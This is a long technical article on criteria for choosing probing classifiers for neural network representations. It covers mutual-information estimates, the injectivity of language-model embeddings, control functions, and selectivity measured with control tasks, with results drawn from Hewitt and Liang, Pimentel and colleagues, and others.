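# Criteria for choosing probes of neural network representations

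## What a probe is and why its choice matters

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a property of an input from a neural network's internal activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers train probes to find out what a network encodes about its inputs, such as whether a language model's activations carry each word's part of speech or the truth of a statement. Belinkov's critical survey, *Probing Classifiers*, names two 2015 studies as perhaps the first, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers on static word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words). Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the same idea to image recognition in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still count probes among the most widely used tools for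 analysing what networks represent.

Researchers disagree about which probe to train. More complex probes generally score higher, but it is often unclear whether the higher score is due to the network or the probe.

### The procedure

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called its activations. The *representation* of an input, or of part of an input such as a single word, is the vector of activations that a given layer computes for it. The *property* is the label that the probe has to predict.

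An experiment in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) shows the steps. It used ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English text.

1. Run the sentences through the network with its weights frozen. No training signal flows back from the probe, so the measurement leaves the network as it was.
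2. Pick a layer and save the activations that it produces for each word. Saving them pays off because training goes over the data many times. Alain and Bengio could push about 100 images a second through an image network called ResNet-50, but could read 6,000 a second from disk once they had stored the activations.
3. Attach a label to every vector, here one of 45 part-of-speech tags.
4. Train the probe on these pairs. Hewitt and Liang had 39,832 training sentences.
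5. Measure how well the probe predicts the labels in sentences that it did not see in training. On ELMo's first contextual layer, their linear probe got 97.2 percent of the tags right.

Step four hides several decisions. A fairly ordinary recent recipe is the one in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026): rescale every dimension of the activations to a common mean and spread, keep a fifth of the data apart, try eight strengths of a penalty on large weights, and retain the one with the lowest error on the part kept apart. (The probe in question predicts a number, a log-probability, so it is a regression and not a classifier. The steps are the same.)

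The held-out test in step five can also overstate how well a probe generalizes, because held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that predict a language learner's proficiency from a model's activations on the learner's writing. The probes did well on unseen texts from the corpora they were trained on but lost accuracy on texts from other corpora, apparently because they relied on a text's topic and language.

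In Belinkov's formal definition of probing, a probe's score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the data used to train and test the probe. People tend to quote the score as if it were a property of the network alone.

### Linear and MLP probes

The two common kinds of probe differ in what they may do with the representation. Write $h$ for a representation of $d$ numbers, and suppose that the property has $k$ possible labels. A linear probe computes

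$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ is a table of $k \times d$ weights and $b$ a list of $k$ constants, all of them set by training. Each label gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities that add up to one.

An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer, and the constants left out for brevity, Hewitt and Liang's version is

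$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

where $g$ replaces every negative number by zero. That small nonlinearity allows the probe to combine activations in ways that no weighted sum can. Suppose that a label applies when exactly one of two activations is on. No linear probe can get all four cases right, and an MLP probe needs only a handful of hidden units to do it.

The MLP probe also has many more weights. With 45 tags and a representation of 1,000 numbers, a linear probe has 45,000 weights, while an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units, Hewitt and Liang's default, has 1,045,000.

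### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Accuracy measures only whether the probe's top guess was right. Training usually minimises a finer measure, *cross-entropy*. This is the average, over the examples, of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The loss on an example is 0 bits if that probability is 1, 1 bit if it is 1/2, and more than 6 bits if it is 1/100.

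Two further quantities describe the data and do not depend on any probe. The *entropy* of a property $T$,

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t),$$

is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the representation $R$. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. *Mutual information* is the difference, $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$, or the number of bits by which the representation reduces the uncertainty of a predictor without limits.

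Take a toy case. Half of the words in a corpus are nouns and half are verbs, so $H(T)$ is exactly 1 bit. The representation takes only two values, A and B, equally often; 90 percent of the words with value A are nouns, and 90 percent of those with value B are verbs. The remaining uncertainty is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1$, about 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is therefore about 0.53 bits. Now compare three probes, all of which guess "noun" for A and "verb" for B but with different confidence:

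| Probability on the favoured label | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Entropy minus cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.68 | 0.32 |

These probes have the same accuracy but different cross-entropies. Cross-entropy is lowest for the probe whose confidence matches the true frequencies. It is never lower than the conditional entropy, so the values in the last column never exceed the true mutual information.

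This matters because nobody knows the true frequencies for a real network. An ideal probe would give the mutual information itself, but that is intractable to compute, as Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) note in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. Researchers can instead train a probe, measure its cross-entropy on held-out data, and subtract that from the entropy of the labels to get a lower-bound estimate. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) did this for BERT, a language model from Google, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They estimated the entropy of English part-of-speech tags at 3.61 bits, and their best probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, which gives an estimate of 3.38 bits of mutual information.

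### Why Alain and Bengio chose linear probes

Alain and Bengio begin with the data-processing inequality, a theorem implying that no layer of a network can hold more information about the input than the layer before it. If a photograph contains a lion, the pixels already contain that information, and later layers can at best preserve it. Yet the later layers are more useful for classifying the photograph. Alain and Bengio write that "computational convenience matters" and illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hex dump of an image file, which is the file's raw bytes printed as text. The hex dump contains more information, but a person in the savannah could act in time only on the photograph.

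Alain and Bengio wanted to measure how easy the information in a layer is to use, and a linear classifier was a natural choice. The last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear map followed by a softmax, so training pushes the final features towards a form in which a linear map can separate the classes. A linear probe at an earlier layer measures how close the features there are to that form. Training a linear probe with cross-entropy is also a convex problem, so a bad score cannot be the result of getting stuck in a poor local minimum. Probes with hidden layers lose that guarantee, and Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use them.

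They tested the idea on ResNet-50, a deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Linear probes at the input got 99 percent of the validation images wrong. The error fell at almost every block and reached 31 percent after the last one. Part of this fall may have occurred because later probes had more features to work with. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel of a layer over the whole image, which left 256 numbers per image at the first block and 2,048 at the last. But the error also fell from 77 to 51 percent across six consecutive blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so the number of features does not explain the whole trend.

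They also attached probes to a small, untrained network and tested them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The error fell from 8 percent at the input to 2 percent in the later layers, even though all the network's weights were random. Random transformations can make a property easier for a linear probe to read, which makes it harder to treat a probe's score as evidence of learning. Belinkov reports that several groups found the same with language, and some of them now compare every score with the same probe's score on a randomised copy of the network.

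### What a high score may reflect

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang objected that, unlike a thermometer, which does not affect the temperature, a probe contributes a good deal to its own score. They preferred to compare probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as on the material.

The objection rests on the fact that if a representation loses nothing about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it that it could have learned from the input itself. For example, a linear probe on raw pixels fails almost completely at classifying images, but a probe with ResNet-50's architecture, trained on the same images as ResNet-50, will do about as well as ResNet-50 does. The representation is the raw pixels in both cases, so all of the improvement comes from the probe.

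Nobody uses a fifty-layer probe in practice, but a probe with one hidden layer can raise the same concern. Pimentel and colleagues cite Cybenko's 1989 theorem that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Between a linear map and a very wide hidden layer, there is no obvious point at which the probe starts to work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the representation. This makes one of Hewitt and Liang's results hard to interpret. Their second task was to find, for each word, the word it grammatically depends on. The simplest probe they tried, a bilinear one (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words), got 89.0 percent right, and an MLP probe got 92.3 percent. The gap could mean that ELMo encodes some of its syntax nonlinearly, or that the MLP probe itself learned some syntax from the annotated sentences.

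Small probes don't fully solve the problem, because a low score is also ambiguous. The property may be absent, or the probe may be too weak to detect it. Conneau and colleagues recommended MLP probes in 2018 because a useful property might be encoded nonlinearly. Pimentel and colleagues go further. They argue that, in terms of information, a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding the structure, so one should always use the probe that scores best.

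Some ambiguities remain whatever the size of the probe. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give the example of a probe that predicts grammatical category with 85 percent accuracy. Many words belong almost exclusively to one category, so the probe may be identifying the word and inferring the category from it. Even where the representation encodes the category, the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues mention that a probe can find information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

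Early probing studies mostly did not distinguish between these possibilities. Belinkov quotes papers that took a good score as a sign of a representation's quality, or of how readable or extractable its information was, often without defining these terms. The later literature uses four criteria instead.

- A probe's accuracy, or the mutual information that it helps to estimate, bears on whether the information is present at all.
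- Selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on a control task with randomly assigned labels, bears on whether the probe memorized.
- Ease of extraction is a matter of how little a predictor needs, in size, data or computation, to recover the property, and so of whether the information is easy to reach.
- To find out whether the network uses the property, researchers measure its causal influence: they remove or alter the property inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes.

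These criteria measure different things, so a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. The hex dump of the lion does well on the first criterion but very badly on the third. Leftover information can be present and easy to extract, yet have no influence on what the network does.

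## Accuracy and the amount of information in a representation

People often describe probing informally as an attempt to find out how much information a representation holds about a property. Pimentel and colleagues take this description literally. They define the amount of information as the mutual information $I(T;R)$ and treat a probe as a way to estimate it, which leads them to advise always using the probe that scores best. The same starting point leads to a theorem implying that mutual information is almost useless for comparing representations.

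### Why a better predictor gives a better estimate

Write $p(t \mid r)$ for the true probability of label $t$ given representation $r$, and $q(t \mid r)$ for the probability that the probe assigns. Multiplying and dividing by the true probability inside the logarithm splits the probe's cross-entropy into two parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(t \mid r)\big] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}\right]$$

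The first part is the conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, averaged over representations. It measures in bits how far the probe is from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. Since $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H_q(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}_r\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

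In the toy case of nouns and verbs, the true mutual information was 0.53 bits. The underconfident probe gave an estimate of 0.48 bits, so its KL divergence was 0.05 bits, and the overconfident probe gave 0.32, a divergence of 0.21.

The bound holds for every probe, however large. A probe's mistakes can only lower the estimate, so of two probes the one with the lower cross-entropy is closer to the truth, and a researcher who prefers a smaller but worse probe is choosing the less accurate instrument. Overfitting is no objection, because a probe that overfits does badly on held-out data and loses the comparison. Nor does anyone have to decide in advance whether the network encodes the property linearly. I think this is a strong argument for anyone who accepts that mutual information is the thing to measure. (Strictly, it favours the probe with the lowest cross-entropy, which is usually but not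 always the one with the highest accuracy.)

The bound holds for the true average, but researchers have only a finite test set. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no high-confidence lower bound can exceed the order of the logarithm of the number of samples. This hardly matters for parts of speech, because sixteen tags can carry at most 4 bits, well below the base-2 logarithm of the 24,958 words in Pimentel and colleagues' English test set, which is about 14.6. The limit would matter for a property with an enormous number of values, such as the identity of the whole sentence.

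### Why the representation has as much information as the sentence

The theorem's one assumption is that every contextual embedding is unique. BERT must give two words different vectors if they are in different sentences or at different positions in the same sentence. Pimentel and colleagues call this assumption mild. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many sentences, but there are uncountably many real vectors, and even vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would coincide with probability zero.

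If the assumption holds, one can in principle recover the sentence from its embeddings, so BERT has an inverse on sentences. Let $S$ be the sentence and $\mathrm{BERT}(S)$ the sequence of its embeddings. Applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

$$I(T;S) \;\geq\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \;\geq\; I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S).$$

The first inequality holds because BERT computes the embeddings from the sentence, and the second because the inverse computes the sentence from the embeddings. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, which means the embeddings contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

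The same holds for a single word. Its vector is unique to one position in one sentence, so some function maps the vector back to the whole sentence. The vector alone therefore contains all the information that the sentence has about the word's tag.

The proof doesn't depend on what BERT learned. Encrypting each sentence with a fixed key is also invertible, so the encrypted text would have just as much information about parts of speech. So would the activations of a network with random weights, as long as different sentences produce different activations. Mutual information is therefore the same for a trained network and an untrained one, or for an early layer and a late one, if both are lossless. Researchers train probes to make these comparisons.

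### Whether embeddings really are unique

The counting argument for the assumption shows that an uncountable space has room for every word in context to have its own vector, but not that a given network gives each one a different vector. For example, a network that ignored word order would map many different sentences to the same vectors.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) filled much of this gap by proving uniqueness for decoder-only transformers, the kind of language model that reads text from left to right and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). For any two different prompts, the squared distance between the final vectors that the network computes is a function of the network's weights. The usual components of a transformer make this function real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of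 weights that has no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some choices of weights give the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights therefore separate the prompts with probability one. This remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps, because they cannot move a region of weights with positive volume into the set where the two vectors are equal.

The proof does not cover BERT, where each word's vector also depends on the words after it. In a left-to-right model, the vector at a word can identify only the text up to that word, so only the last vector identifies the whole text. In "love is blind", the vector at "love" has no information about "is blind", so it may have less information about the tag of "love" than the full sentence does.

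Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in practice. They took 100,000 prompts, compared the last vectors of about 5 billion pairs in each model, and found no two the same. Then they took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. Their algorithm also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from a layer's vectors at all positions in GPT-2 Small, without an error and in 28 seconds on average.

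### What limited precision changes

All of this treats activations as real numbers, but computers store them with a limited number of bits. Pimentel and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore this. With limited precision, their assumption that every sentence has its own vector can't be literally true, because there are infinitely many sentences and only finitely many vectors. For instance, a vector of 768 numbers with 32 bits each has $2^{24{,}576}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 120,000 tokens, each additional token multiplies the number of possible texts by about $2^{17}$, so there are more texts of 1,460 tokens than there are vectors, and some of those texts must share one. Shorter texts could all have their own vectors, but whether they do depends on how far apart the network puts them.

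von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, makes this precise. Suppose that the two closest representations in a set are a distance $m$ apart, that each has $d$ coordinates, and that the computer rounds every coordinate to a grid with step $\delta$. Rounding moves a coordinate by at most $\delta/2$, and hence a whole vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two vectors can only merge if these movements close the distance between them, so there is no collision as long as

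$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Von Strauss drew prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts and compared the last vectors that models of the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families computed for them. No two vectors coincided at the models' ordinary precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits a modest number did, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no coinciding vectors at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, which leaves the activations fine-grained.

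A few collisions would make little difference to the theorem. Suppose one word in a thousand shares its vector with a word in another context. With 16 tags, each such word can lose at most 4 bits, so the average loss is at most 0.004 bits. The representation then has nearly as much information as the sentence, and the difficulty for the criterion is the same. Precision has more effect on how hard the information is to extract. Two vectors that differ only in their last few digits are distinct, but a probe would need many examples to learn to tell them apart.

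### Control functions and information gain

Even if the total amount of information is the same for every lossless network, one might still ask which part of it comes from context. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can label them from the word alone. To label a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, the probe also needs information from the rest of the sentence.

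Pimentel and colleagues separate the two with a *control function*, a function $\mathbf{c}$ of the representation that discards what the researcher wants to measure. They proposed control functions as an alternative to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which they criticise. Theirs have two steps. The first maps a contextual vector to the word it stands for, which is possible if embeddings are unique. The second looks up a fixed vector for that word, the same in every sentence, so the result identifies the word but carries nothing about its context.

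The *gain* $\mathcal{G}$ is the information that the control function throws away, or the mutual information before applying it minus the mutual information after. The entropy of the labels cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

$$\mathcal{G} = H(T \mid \mathbf{c}(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

This is also the conditional mutual information $I(T;R \mid \mathbf{c}(R))$, the information about $T$ that the representation adds to the output of the control function. It cannot be negative, by the data-processing inequality.

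To estimate the gain, one trains a probe on the representations and another on the control vectors, and subtracts the first cross-entropy from the second. Write $\mathrm{KL}_R$ and $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathbf{c}}$ for the average divergences of the two probes from the truth. Then

$$\text{estimated gain} = \mathcal{G} + \mathrm{KL}_{\mathbf{c}} - \mathrm{KL}_R.$$

This estimate lacks the best feature of the original bound, which was that a probe's mistakes could only lower the estimate of mutual information. A poor probe on the control vectors makes the estimated gain too large, while a poor probe on the representations makes it too small, possibly negative. It is still sensible to use the best available probe for each, but doing so doesn't make the two errors cancel.

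*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* also recommends choosing probes by comparison with a control, rather than by cross-entropy on the real task alone. According to its analysis, it makes no difference whether the control is applied to the labels or the representations, as long as it is random.

### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. The sentences and labels came from Universal Dependencies, a set of treebanks with a common annotation scheme. In one task, the probe predicted a word's part of speech. In the other, it received the vectors of a word and its syntactic head and predicted the relation between them, such as subject or object.

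The first control replaced each word with its vector from fastText, which learns a single vector for each word from text. The second, "one-hot", started each word with an arbitrary vector and adjusted it while training the probe. An appendix adds a third, with random vectors that stayed fixed.

The probes were MLPs in which each hidden layer had half as many units as the one before. For every estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout (switching off random units during training to reduce overfitting). They kept the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, then measured its cross-entropy on a separate test set so that choosing the best of 50 would not make the result look better than it was.

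The table gives the results in bits. The first five columns of figures are for parts of speech, and the last is for syntactic relations.

| Language | Training words | Entropy | Cross-entropy, BERT | Cross-entropy, fastText | Gain over fastText | Gain, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
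| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
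| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

(Some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference of the two cross-entropies because of rounding.)

In English, BERT's vectors gave 0.16 bits more information about parts of speech than fastText's, or 4.4 percent of the entropy. The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For syntactic relations, which depend more on context, the gain was positive in all eleven, but it was at most 12 percent of the entropy (in English) and less than 5 percent in five languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most of the information about parts of speech is in the word itself, which makes part-of-speech tagging a poor test of what contextual embeddings add.

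The negative gains are impossible in theory, because a probe on BERT's vectors could identify the word, recall its fastText vector, and classify from that, doing exactly as well as the fastText probe. None of the 50 probes in Turkish or Basque did that well. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to finite training data, which makes sense because the Turkish probe would have to learn the equivalent of the fastText dictionary from 37,769 words. The amount of data alone does not predict the sign of the gain, since Finnish has over 160,000 training words and a negative gain, while Marathi has fewer than 3,000 and a positive one. The sign depends on which of the two probes falls further short of its best possible performance, and by how much.

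I would be almost as careful with the positive gains. FastText, one-hot and random vectors identify only the word, so in theory they contain the same information about its tag. In English, their probes reached cross-entropies of 0.39, 0.64 and 0.72 bits, respectively. At least 0.25 bits of the one-hot figure must therefore be the probe's error, which is more than the estimated gain of BERT over fastText.

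Korean is a more extreme case. The true gain cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains once the word is known, which Pimentel and colleagues estimate at 0.14 bits by counting words and tags in the treebank. Yet the estimated gain is 0.27 bits over fastText and 0.82 bits over one-hot vectors. They warn that estimates from counts tend to be too low when many words are rare, so the true limit may be higher than 0.14 bits, but this probably doesn't explain a gain nearly six times as high. A one-hot probe can only guess at words that were not in its training data, so much of the information that BERT seems to add in Korean may be help with unfamiliar words rather than knowledge of the context.

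Pimentel and Cotterell, two of the same group, later tested the effect of training data directly in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They trained probes in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish on anything from a single example to an entire treebank. With enough English data, part-of-speech probes on random word vectors slowly approached the results of probes on fastText vectors, as they should if both kinds of vector contain the same information. When probes for English syntactic relations had very few training examples, those on vectors from BERT and two similar models did worse than predictions based only on the overall frequencies of the labels. Probes on fastText vectors did better than those predictions even then. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the poor results to overfitting, which happens easily when a probe has many dimensions and little data. The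 results support the finite-data explanation of the negative gains. They also mean that a difference in estimated information can reflect how quickly a probe learns from a representation.

### What a perfect probe would measure

Suppose that someone did have perfect probes. Both divergences would be zero, and the estimated gain would equal the true one. Since the representation has the same information as the sentence, and the control the same as the word $W$, the result would be

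$$I(T;S) - I(T;W) = I(T;S \mid W).$$

The formula no longer depends on the network. It measures how much a sentence tells us about the tag of a word we already know, which is a fact about English or Turkish. A linguist may well want that number, but it would be the same for every lossless network, trained or not. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves. The advice to use the best possible probe thus works against its own purpose, because the closer the probe gets to the ideal, the less its score depends on which network produced the representations.

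In practice the estimates differ between representations because real probes are imperfect. The interesting information is therefore in how far the probe falls short with each representation. BERT's margin over fastText in English reflects how much easier its vectors make the task for an MLP trained on 203,762 words, and a different probe or treebank would give a different margin. Cross-entropy combines that difficulty with the uncertainty in the language itself and does not show how much is due to each.

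Methods that intervene on the network can still have the same problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements an algorithm by altering the network's activations and checking whether its output changes as the algorithm predicts. The test requires a map between the activations and the algorithm's variables. They prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complex and different inputs always produce different activations, then, under a few further assumptions, any network matches any algorithm. In their experiments, even language models with random weights matched perfectly. They add that the probing literature never settled how to trade a probe's complexity against its accuracy.

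Mutual information can show whether a representation contains any information about a property, but a lossless network preserves all the information in its input, so this is known before training a probe. To distinguish between representations, a criterion must either limit the predictor in some way, such as by its size, its training data or the family of functions it may use (the approach behind V-information), or depend on what the network itself does with the property. Pimentel and colleagues ended by urging the field to pursue ease of extraction, but they did not try to define it.

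## Selectivity and control tasks

A perfect probe would score the same on every lossless representation, so researchers comparing representations need to know how an imperfect probe gets its score. One way is memorization, which Hewitt and Liang studied. A probe that can tell which word a vector stands for can learn that word's usual part of speech from the labelled data. To measure how much a probe can memorize, they also trained it on a task with random labels, which no network could have learned beforehand.

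Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on the same work, illustrates the problem with an invented language. Linguists sort its words into three classes, Q, R and S, but the network's representations do not distinguish R from S. If the representations contain no other information, a probe will confuse the two classes, and a researcher can correctly conclude that the network does not separate them. If the representations also identify each word, the probe can learn from the labels which words are R and which are S. Its score then rises, and the researcher can no longer tell from it that the network does not separate the two classes.

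### How to build a control task

A control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task. Each distinct word gets a random label, chosen independently of other words' labels, and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can therefore learn the task only by memorizing each word's label.

For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word one of the 45 real tags, with probability roughly proportional to how often the tag occurs. For syntactic heads, the label is a position in the sentence, and a fixed position wouldn't work because sentences differ in length. They therefore assign each word one of three rules with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

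The table shows both tasks for the sentence "She gave the dog the bone", with one possible draw of the random labels.

| Position | Word | Real tag | Control tag | Real head | Control rule | Control head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She | pronoun | preposition | gave | last word | bone |
| 2 | gave | verb | noun | (root, not scored) | itself | (not scored) |
| 3 | the | determiner | verb | dog | first word | She |
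| 4 | dog | noun | adjective | gave | itself | dog |
| 5 | the | determiner | verb | bone | first word | She |
| 6 | bone | noun | noun | gave | first word | She |

The two occurrences of "the" have different real heads but the same control head. In "Problems dog the project", "dog" is a verb, but its control tag is still "adjective".

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe can't memorize words it has never seen, so the best possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus whatever the probe gets right by chance on the rest.

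The control for heads involves slightly more than memorization, because the probe also has to find the first or last word of the sentence.

### Linear and MLP probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's first contextual layer in three settings. The default had 1,000 hidden units and no regularization, and the second added dropout with probability 0.4. For the third, they chose hyperparameters by hand to get high selectivity without losing much accuracy. The simplest probe was linear for tags and bilinear for heads.

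| Setting | Probe | Tags, real | Tags, control | Selectivity | Heads, real | Heads, control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Default | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Default | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Dropout | Linear or bilinear | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
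| Dropout | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Dropout | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Hand-picked | Linear or bilinear | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Hand-picked | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Hand-picked | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

(In their running text, Hewitt and Liang quote 16.7 and 1.3 as default selectivities for the bilinear probe and the two-layer MLP on heads. According to the table, those figures belong to the probes with dropout.)

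With default settings, the linear probe and the one-layer MLP predict real tags almost equally well, but the MLP scores more than 20 points higher on random ones. Memorization could easily explain its 0.1-point lead on real tags. The MLP leads by 3.3 points on heads, but there it does even better on the random task than on the real one. The linear probe also memorizes a good deal, since its 71.2 percent accuracy on random tags is far above what guessing among 45 tags would achieve.

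Several ways of restricting a probe raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, though none did so over a broad range of settings. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked for tags, and 50 units worked for heads. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also helped for tags, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the random one, but it greatly reduced accuracy on heads. A penalty on large weights was most useful for heads, provided it was the right strength. Early stopping hardly affected selectivity on tags but improved it for MLPs on heads.

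Dropout was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, but it did not reliably make MLPs selective. At a probability of 0.4, it slightly lowered the selectivity of both MLPs on tags and of the two-layer MLP on heads. But it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity on heads from 6.6 to 16.7, the highest value for that task in the table and about twice that of the hand-picked bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang write that their hand-picked probes were considerably more selective than those with dropout "in all cases", which is wrong for the bilinear probe.

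For the hand-picked results on tags, Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe by making it compress each vector to ten numbers before scoring the tags. The MLPs had ten hidden units according to the table caption, but 45 according to the running text. If the caption is right, the linear probe and the one-layer MLP had the same number of weights and differed only in the nonlinearity, yet the MLP got 80.6 percent of the random tags right and the linear probe 64.0 percent. The number of weights would then be a poor guide to how much a probe can memorize.

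Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten MLPs on real part-of-speech tags. The MLPs were better at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases such as "rental equipment". The linear probes were better at singular proper nouns, because the MLPs tended to label names ending in -s, such as the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that an MLP can separately detect that a word is a name and that it looks plural, then combine the two into a distinction the network did not make.

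### Untrained networks and the ranking of layers

An older control keeps the task but replaces the trained network with one of the same kind whose weights are random. In 2018, Zhang and Bowman found that probes got almost the same tagging accuracy from both types of network, but that trained networks did clearly better when the probes had less training data. Probes that predicted the identity of nearby words did best on the untrained network, so Zhang and Bowman attributed the trained networks' advantage in tagging to linguistic information rather than easier memorization.

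Comparing a network with an untrained version tests the claim that training put the information there. It doesn't measure how much the probe can memorize, so Hewitt and Liang recommend control tasks as a complement. They used both controls on ELMo. Their untrained version kept ELMo's trained vectors for individual words but passed them through a recurrent network with random weights, so only the handling of context was untrained. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy, then selectivity, for probes with default settings.

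| Representation | Tags, linear | Tags, MLP | Heads, bilinear | Heads, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 / 20.6 | 97.1 / 1.6 | 79.9 / −4.3 | 86.5 / −9.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.3 / 4.5 | 89.7 / 6.7 | 92.5 / −1.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 / 31.4 | 97.0 / 8.8 | 84.5 / 6.2 | 89.5 / 1.4 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 in every column, but layer 2 has higher selectivity in three of the four. Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2's advantage as consistent across all probes, but the bilinear probe is half a point more selective on layer 1. That difference is too small to mean much, because their two tables give 89.0 and 89.7 percent for what should be the same bilinear probe on layer 1, so separate runs can apparently differ by more than half a point.

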